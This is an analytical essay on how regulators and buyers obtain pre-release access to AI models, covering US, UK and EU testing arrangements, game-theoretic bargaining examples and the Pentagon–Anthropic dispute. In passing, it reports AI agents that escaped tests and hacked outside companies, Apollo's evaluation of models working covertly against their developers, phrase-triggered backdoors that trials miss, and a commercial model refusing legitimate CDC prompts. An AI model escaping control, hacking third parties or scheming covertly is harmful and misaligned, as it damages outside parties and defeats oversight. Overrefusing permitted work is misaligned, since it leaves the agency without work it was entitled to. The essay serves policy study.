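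The agreements came a day after reports that the administration, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, was considering an executive order to require review before release. The companies can hardly have negotiated five agreements in a day, but they may have heard about the plan earlier and hurried to sign.

Google, Microsoft and xAI had gone 20 months without joining OpenAI and Anthropic in these agreements. CAISI didn't publicly say that it took their absence as a sign that their models were dangerous. Meta, which also develops large models, still wasn't among the five companies with agreements in May. These cases are hard to reconcile with any theory in which a refusal leads the government to suspect that a company's models are dangerous.

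The executive order that followed on June 2 made participation voluntary for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a classified threshold for hacking ability, and its director decides which models cross it. The government then asks the developers of those models for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors.

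The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). But it didn't disclose the document, the measures the tests would use or when they would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News. Developers may have seen it privately. A developer that hasn't seen it can't tell what would happen if it refused, and may assume there would be no consequences.

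CAISI's position has also weakened. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* describes the renamed unit as having no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year. It says the unit had stopped publishing its assessments and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Such an agency could still run an outside test, but a developer might doubt that anyone would publish the result.

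The US government's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Five days later, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Neither step gives government testers access to an unreleased model.

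### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It acts through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request the developer's documents and other information | When it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through a programming interface or other means, including source code | When the information is insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
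| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it considers this necessary |
| 101 | Fine the developer | When the developer breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the Office's other powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. A regulation in force since August 10 sets out the technical means of access and how outside experts are selected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft regulation would have let the Commission require access to model weights and the computers that host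 the model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In others, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release.

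The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering was optional. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, such as a finished product built on a model, but requests to developers of general-purpose *models* are legally binding because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The AI Office asked them for more after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about the summer's hacking incidents were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The Commission says several companies have complied with its requests,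 but a spokesman declined to give The New Indian Express details for *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. These accounts describe the Commission obtaining documents, but not using Article 92 to obtain a model.

### Does the power reach an unreleased model?

The Commission's power to evaluate models before release is doubtful. The power covers only general-purpose models, and the AI Act's definition of these excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* presents the power and the definition together.

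The Commission takes the broader view that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official then gave a narrower version of the Commission's view, saying it won't enforce the Act during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

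These statements are consistent if a developer's duties begin during training but the Commission enforces them only after a release or an escape. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office can get access to models and run its own evaluations. Yet he and three other lawmakers have complained that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

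If the regulator in our example were the Commission, it would therefore have no secure right to test the developer's model during the six weeks before release. It could warn the developer that it would demand access on release day and might later restrict the model. That would give the developer some reason to cooperate early. American regulators had more power over Volkswagen because the company couldn't sell its 2016 diesel cars without a certificate. The EU doesn't require comparable approval for a general-purpose model, so the developer can sell it while the Commission investigates.

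The developer may also doubt that the Commission would use its full powers. An EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use them against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks.

A duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee that the Commission hears about them, either. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the summer's hacks before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a required report on an earlier incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The AI Office has a whistleblower channel, which might help it find such omissions.

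### Compulsion is different from bypass

The Commission's powers are a form of compulsion, because the law penalizes developers that refuse. A regulator that uses bypass instead gets its information without the developer's help.

Suppose the regulator in the running example can't test from outside, but a law imposes a fine of 20 on any developer that refuses access. Both types of developer would give access without an inducement, just as they would if the law required an outside test after every refusal.

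If a developer refuses legally required access and pays the fine, the regulator learns only that it refused, whereas an outside test could have shown some of what the model can do. Legal demands also work only where the law applies, and a developer may be able to satisfy one by giving four days' access to a filtered model.

Outside testing and legal powers to demand access can support each other. The Commission could use an outside test of the released version to show that a developer's documents were incomplete, and then demand deeper access under Article 92. Similarly, road tests gave American regulators grounds to withhold Volkswagen's certificates. A regulator with good outside tests would know better what to demand and could catch some developers that comply in name only.

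### When two governments want the same model

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan. An administration official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

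Anthropic seems to have complied. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said only a set of US organisations had access. According to NDTV Profit, it gave AISI no explanation. But OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to AISI before release, so either US agencies had already tested that model or the policy had exceptions.

AISI could have learned little about Mythos 5.1 from being refused access to it. The White House's request covered harmless and dangerous models alike, so a developer could have refused for reasons unrelated to whether its model was dangerous. But until the request became public, British officials couldn't be sure that it was the reason for the refusal.

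The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the next day that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and said a summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach it. Britain appears to have regained access by bargaining with Washington, where the obstacle was. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

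The EU had a similar problem with an earlier Mythos model. American export controls restricted the model, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test it, according to Boursorama. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Even if the EU had a clear right to demand an unreleased model, the developer would be in a difficult position if American law forbade handing it over.

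In the running example, one government can weaken another's threat. If Washington made a developer lose 6 for sharing its model with Britain, the low type would lose 3 by accepting Britain's offer of 5, instead of gaining 3. It would therefore refuse, and the high type could then safely refuse too. Britain would have to offer just over 8 to make the threat work again.

The US could weaken Britain's threat to run an outside test even by sharing its own test results. Suppose US testers catch 60% of dangerous capabilities and share a clean result with Britain. Britain's estimate of the chance that a high type's model is dangerous then falls from 70% to 48%. An outside test would be worth about 24 to Britain and cost it 25, so a high type that had passed the American test could refuse Britain access without risking an outside test. Some dangerous models would reach the public because neither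 government found it worth the cost to check for what the other had missed.

Governments can also strengthen each other's threats by sharing the cost of a test. Suppose Britain and the United States each value discovering a dangerous capability at 50 and think there is a 40% chance that a model has one. A perfect outside test is then worth 20 to each. If the test costs 25, neither would pay for it alone, but each would pay half, so their joint threat to test would be credible even if they learned nothing from a developer's refusal. AISI and CAISI have assessed a Chinese model together, though after its release.

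A second government can also add to the harm. In an earlier example, an outside test would harm the developer by only 10, so the regulator had to offer more than 5 to persuade a high type. If another government would use the same result to delay the release in its own market, harming the developer by a further 10, the total harm would return to 20 and an offer of just over 2 would be enough.

Once a developer has prepared a model for one government's testers, giving another's access should also take less work, because the staff have already set up a version without filters and written the instructions. The second government can offer less in return for access, and it has more reason to be suspicious if the developer says it is too busy. This advantage disappears if each government insists on its own tests, secure site and publication rules, or if the first government forbids the developer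 from giving the second access.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The summer's hacking incidents also led to a form of access that governments don't control. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's first agreements are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

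- Apollo will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, for signs that they could work covertly against their developers' intentions. It will also judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training.
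- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of a model, and can talk to the staff responsible. A government that tests only a nearly finished model gets much less access. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and governments will depend largely on what they publish.

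The incidents explain OpenAI's original promise better than political pressure does. They had damaged outside companies, and OpenAI's internal checks had visibly failed. ITPro says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act and that OpenAI admits this, but the passage it quotes says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments. The Accord can't explain the original promise, because OpenAI made that promise about two weeks before signing the Accord.

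Pressure on OpenAI was still growing when it announced the four agreements. California had sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may have affected when OpenAI announced the agreements or how it described them, but it can't have prompted the company's earlier promise.

No outside test could have replaced this access, since outsiders can't query a model while it trains. The incidents revealed some of the same information, but they seriously harmed the companies the agents broke into. A developer that expects more incidents may want to give evaluators inside access before the next one, to prevent it and to show that it tried.

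### What moved the developers?

The table sets the government arrangements against the four conditions.

| Arrangement | Can an outside test finish before release? | Would an outside test hurt the developer? | Would a developer with little to hide accept? | Would the government act on a refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, since 2023 | No | Only after release, and less with filters on | Yes, for expert help | No public sign of it |
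| US agreements, 2024 | No | Only after release, and less with filters on | Yes, for expert help | No public sign of it |
| US agreements, May 2026 | No | Only after release, and less with filters on | Yes, for expert help | Perhaps, by making review mandatory |
| EU requests, August 2026 | No | It could support a fine or a restriction | Yes, to avoid a fine | Yes by law, but perhaps reluctantly |

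None of the four arrangements meets the first condition when the model is closed. A threat to start testing on release day would have been weaker, because the developer would already be earning money from the model.

The threat of a new law could have put more pressure on developers than the threat of a test. It also resembles the threat in the running example. A government may not want to legislate, because a law takes time and makes enemies. But if developers refuse to cooperate voluntarily, legislators may conclude that voluntary testing doesn't work and that a law is worth the trouble. Developers that foresee this have a reason to cooperate even though no law is on the way yet.

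A developer might decline to sign an agreement, hoping that its rivals' cooperation will be enough to hold off a legal requirement. This strategy is harder once nearly all developers have signed, because the few that haven't are easy to name. That pressure may have helped CAISI in May 2026, when five large developers had agreements and officials were reportedly considering a mandatory review.

Fear of legislation can't fully explain why developers give governments access. Developers kept giving models to American and British testers even though Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. They also provided versions with reduced safeguards, though a company that only wanted to please a minister could have offered much shallower access. The desire for expert help explains this better, since government testers can tell a developer more about its filters when they can also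 see the model without them.

Reputation probably mattered too, especially in 2024, when both companies publicly praised the agreements, but it is a weaker explanation for tests that the public never hears about. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI in 2026, two months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. It may have wanted the testers' help, or to show that it could still work with the government.

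CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models come closest to bypass, since it ran them without the developers' cooperation. But CAISI doesn't appear to have offered those developers a way to avoid the tests by granting access earlier. The tests show that a government can carry out a threat to test without cooperation once a model is released. To learn whether the threat can win access before release, a government would first have to ask the developer for access and say that it will test the model anyway if the developer refuses.

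## How does a buyer's leverage differ from a regulator's?

Unlike a regulator, a bank that bypasses a developer gets a working product from someone else, so the developer loses the sale without anyone having to punish it. The bank also mostly hopes to learn that the model is very capable, which a developer can prove, while the regulator often worries that it is too capable.

### Leaving for a rival, or building

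Suppose the bank already knows a rival's model well and would gain 3 by buying it. The developer's new model is worth 20 to the bank if it is strong, meaning it rarely breaks the payment software, and 11 if it is weak. The bank thinks the two are equally likely. The developer asks for 13 and refuses a trial.

Buying the model untested would gain the bank 15.5 − 13 = 2.5 on average. Going to the rival would gain it 3, so its threat to leave is credible even if it learns nothing from the refusal. With a trial, the bank would buy the model if it proved strong and gain 7, or otherwise go to the rival and gain 3. That averages 5, which is 2 more than going to the rival without a trial, so the trial is worth having if it costs less than 2.

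Building in-house can give the bank the same leverage as a rival seller. The bank could download an open-weight model, train it further on its own software and run it on its own servers. This takes engineers and many months, but it works even if every seller refuses a trial. A bank that already employs a small AI team has some of the engineers it needs, which makes the threat easier to believe.

The threat weakens once the bank depends on the developer. If switching to the rival would cost the bank 1 in retraining and rewriting software, the rival is worth only 2, and the bank would rather buy the developer's next version untested. The bank should ask for the right to test later versions in its first contract, before it depends on the developer.

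### Proof of strength, and faults

A bank buying a model can test how capable it is on a private set of a few hundred past jobs, and a developer with a strong model has a strong incentive to try hard on that test.

When the bank looks for faults, it is in the same position as a regulator, because no trial can prove that a model has none. If the model makes 300 edits without breaking anything, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its edits break something. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 edits without a failure. However many edits it checks, the bank could still miss a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.

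Ordinary faults tend to show up in use, which gives the bank one advantage over the regulator. It can hold back part of the price for a year, or write a charge for each failure into the contract. But it has little reason to ask about dangers to other people, since a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen may still edit payment software well.

### When evidence helps the seller too

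A demand for proof doesn't necessarily hurt sellers. *Hard Evidence and Welfare in Adverse Selection Environments* (Pram, 2017) studies people who can obtain hard evidence about themselves. The evidence must be true but can be incomplete, and its holder decides whether to show it.

In Pram's example, students would pay $8 or $9 for a cinema ticket and everyone else would pay $10 or $11. If the cinema has to set one price, it makes the most profit at $10, so the students stay at home. Once students can show an identity card, the cinema charges them $8. It still charges everyone else $10, because students weren't buying at that price, so if $11 had been more profitable, the cinema would have charged it already.

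Pram proves that this can happen in many settings. There is an equilibrium in which evidence leaves no type worse off and some types better off, provided that:

- some types would take their outside option if nobody could show evidence;
- at least one of them would do better than its outside option if the other side dealt with that group alone;
- either types who want a larger deal more always come in the same order, or the other side's payoff from a given deal doesn't depend on the type.

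In the cinema example the buyer is the informed side, but the argument also works when the informed side is a developer selling to the bank. Suppose the bank now names the price and there are four equally common kinds of developer. Each could serve another customer with the computing capacity it would use for the bank. The bank can still gain 3 from the rival's model.

| Developer's model | Worth to the bank | Developer's earnings elsewhere | Developer's extra profit without a trial | Developer's extra profit with a trial |
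| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | 20 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Without a trial, the bank's best offer is 6. Developers with weak models accept, those with strong models sell elsewhere, and the bank gains 4 on average, including when it buys from the rival. An offer of 13 would attract every developer, but the bank would gain only 2.5.

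With a trial that only strong models can pass, the bank offers 13 for a pass and 6 otherwise. Its average gain rises to 6. Developers with weak models get the same price as before, and one kind of developer with a strong model earns 1 more. No developer wants to fail on purpose, because the bank would then offer only 6.

The effect of a trial depends on how much a strong model is worth to the bank. If it were worth 40, the bank would offer every developer 13 even without a trial, so none would be left out. A trial would then help only the bank, by cutting the price it pays for weak models to 6.

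Developers can also lose by proving too much. If the bank could see exactly what each one would earn elsewhere, it would offer that amount and keep the whole gain. Pram finds that this outcome is also an equilibrium, because the side setting the price can turn away anyone who brings less evidence than it expects. A planner can prevent it by limiting what evidence exists, as with a student card, which shows that its holder is a student but not what she would pay. An independent laboratory could do this for the bank and its suppliers by certifying only whether a model had passed.

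A regulator looking for a dangerous capability gets less help from the result, because developers whose models lack the capability can't prove it.

### What federal buyers ask for

The US government is a large buyer of AI with published purchasing rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test AI before using it where it could seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't see the code, model or data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing its answers. In effect, the memorandum requires a small outside test. In a companion memorandum, M-25-22, the Office told agencies to guard against depending on one vendor.

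Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies buying large language models to get the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluations, but the memorandum advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. Large developers already publish much of the required material, so these rules probably give agencies little that an outsider couldn't find.

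The Pentagon asks for much more, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support classified work. Before anyone can use a new Claude model in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and run their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests take place before military use, but a similar model may already have been released to the public.

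General testing can still miss problems that matter to a particular customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. A trial with the agency's own prompts would probably have found the problem before anyone relied on the model.

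### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from. He said that if it didn't agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

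Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The courts have split. On August 27 the California court struck down one designation and the wider ban on contractors, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring a supplier to intend harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion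 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also concluded that the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had prompted the order.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Case*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

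Anthropic wasn't very worried about losing the Pentagon as a customer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But accepting the clause would have meant giving up limits that Anthropic called essential to its purpose.

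Hegseth's ban on contractors was a far larger threat, which no private buyer could make. Anthropic still didn't accept the clause, though it says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has assessed that figure.

The company may also have doubted that the Pentagon wanted to do without Claude. The California court noted that using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

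But the Pentagon did carry out the threat, which may strengthen its position with other suppliers now that they have seen what can happen if they refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Some developers may instead decide that selling to the Pentagon is too risky, and would then never reach the stage at which it could ask to test their models.

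The Pentagon was already testing each model, and Anthropic had openly explained why it thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so the dispute wasn't about what Claude could do. Anthropic's refusal showed how much it cared about the two restrictions, but didn't reveal any hidden fault or capability. Anthropic would probably have resisted a demand for test results less, because sharing results takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy but doesn't require a developer to permit a use it objects to.

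### When one developer is ahead

The bank's threat to leave depended on having a good alternative. Suppose the developer's model is so far ahead that buying the rival's would leave the bank only 1 better off, instead of 3. The bank would now accept the untested model at 13, and the developer could charge almost 14.5 before the bank left. The bank also learns less from a refusal, because a developer with more customers than computing capacity may turn down every request for a trial, however good its model is.

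Anthropic's Mythos model put the US government in a similar position. In April 2026, about six weeks after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, the company announced that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity. News reports cited by the California court said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws.

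The agencies didn't need a threat to get access to Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing it to anyone outside the company, later gave government partners access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. A developer that is ahead of its competitors may still want important customers to try its model early. But it can choose which customers get access and what they may test, and a buyer that insists on a long trial may lose its place to one that doesn't.

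A developer's lead may last only a few months, as AISI's tests of open-weight models suggest, so the bank can also threaten to wait. Suppose that buying a better rival model in four months would leave the bank 5 ahead, and that each month of waiting costs it 0.5. Waiting is then worth 3, more than the 2.5 the bank expects from buying untested at 13, so the developer has a reason to allow the trial. If each month costs 1, waiting is worth only 1 and the threat fails. It will often fail for buyers that need a model to fix security flaws before attackers find them.
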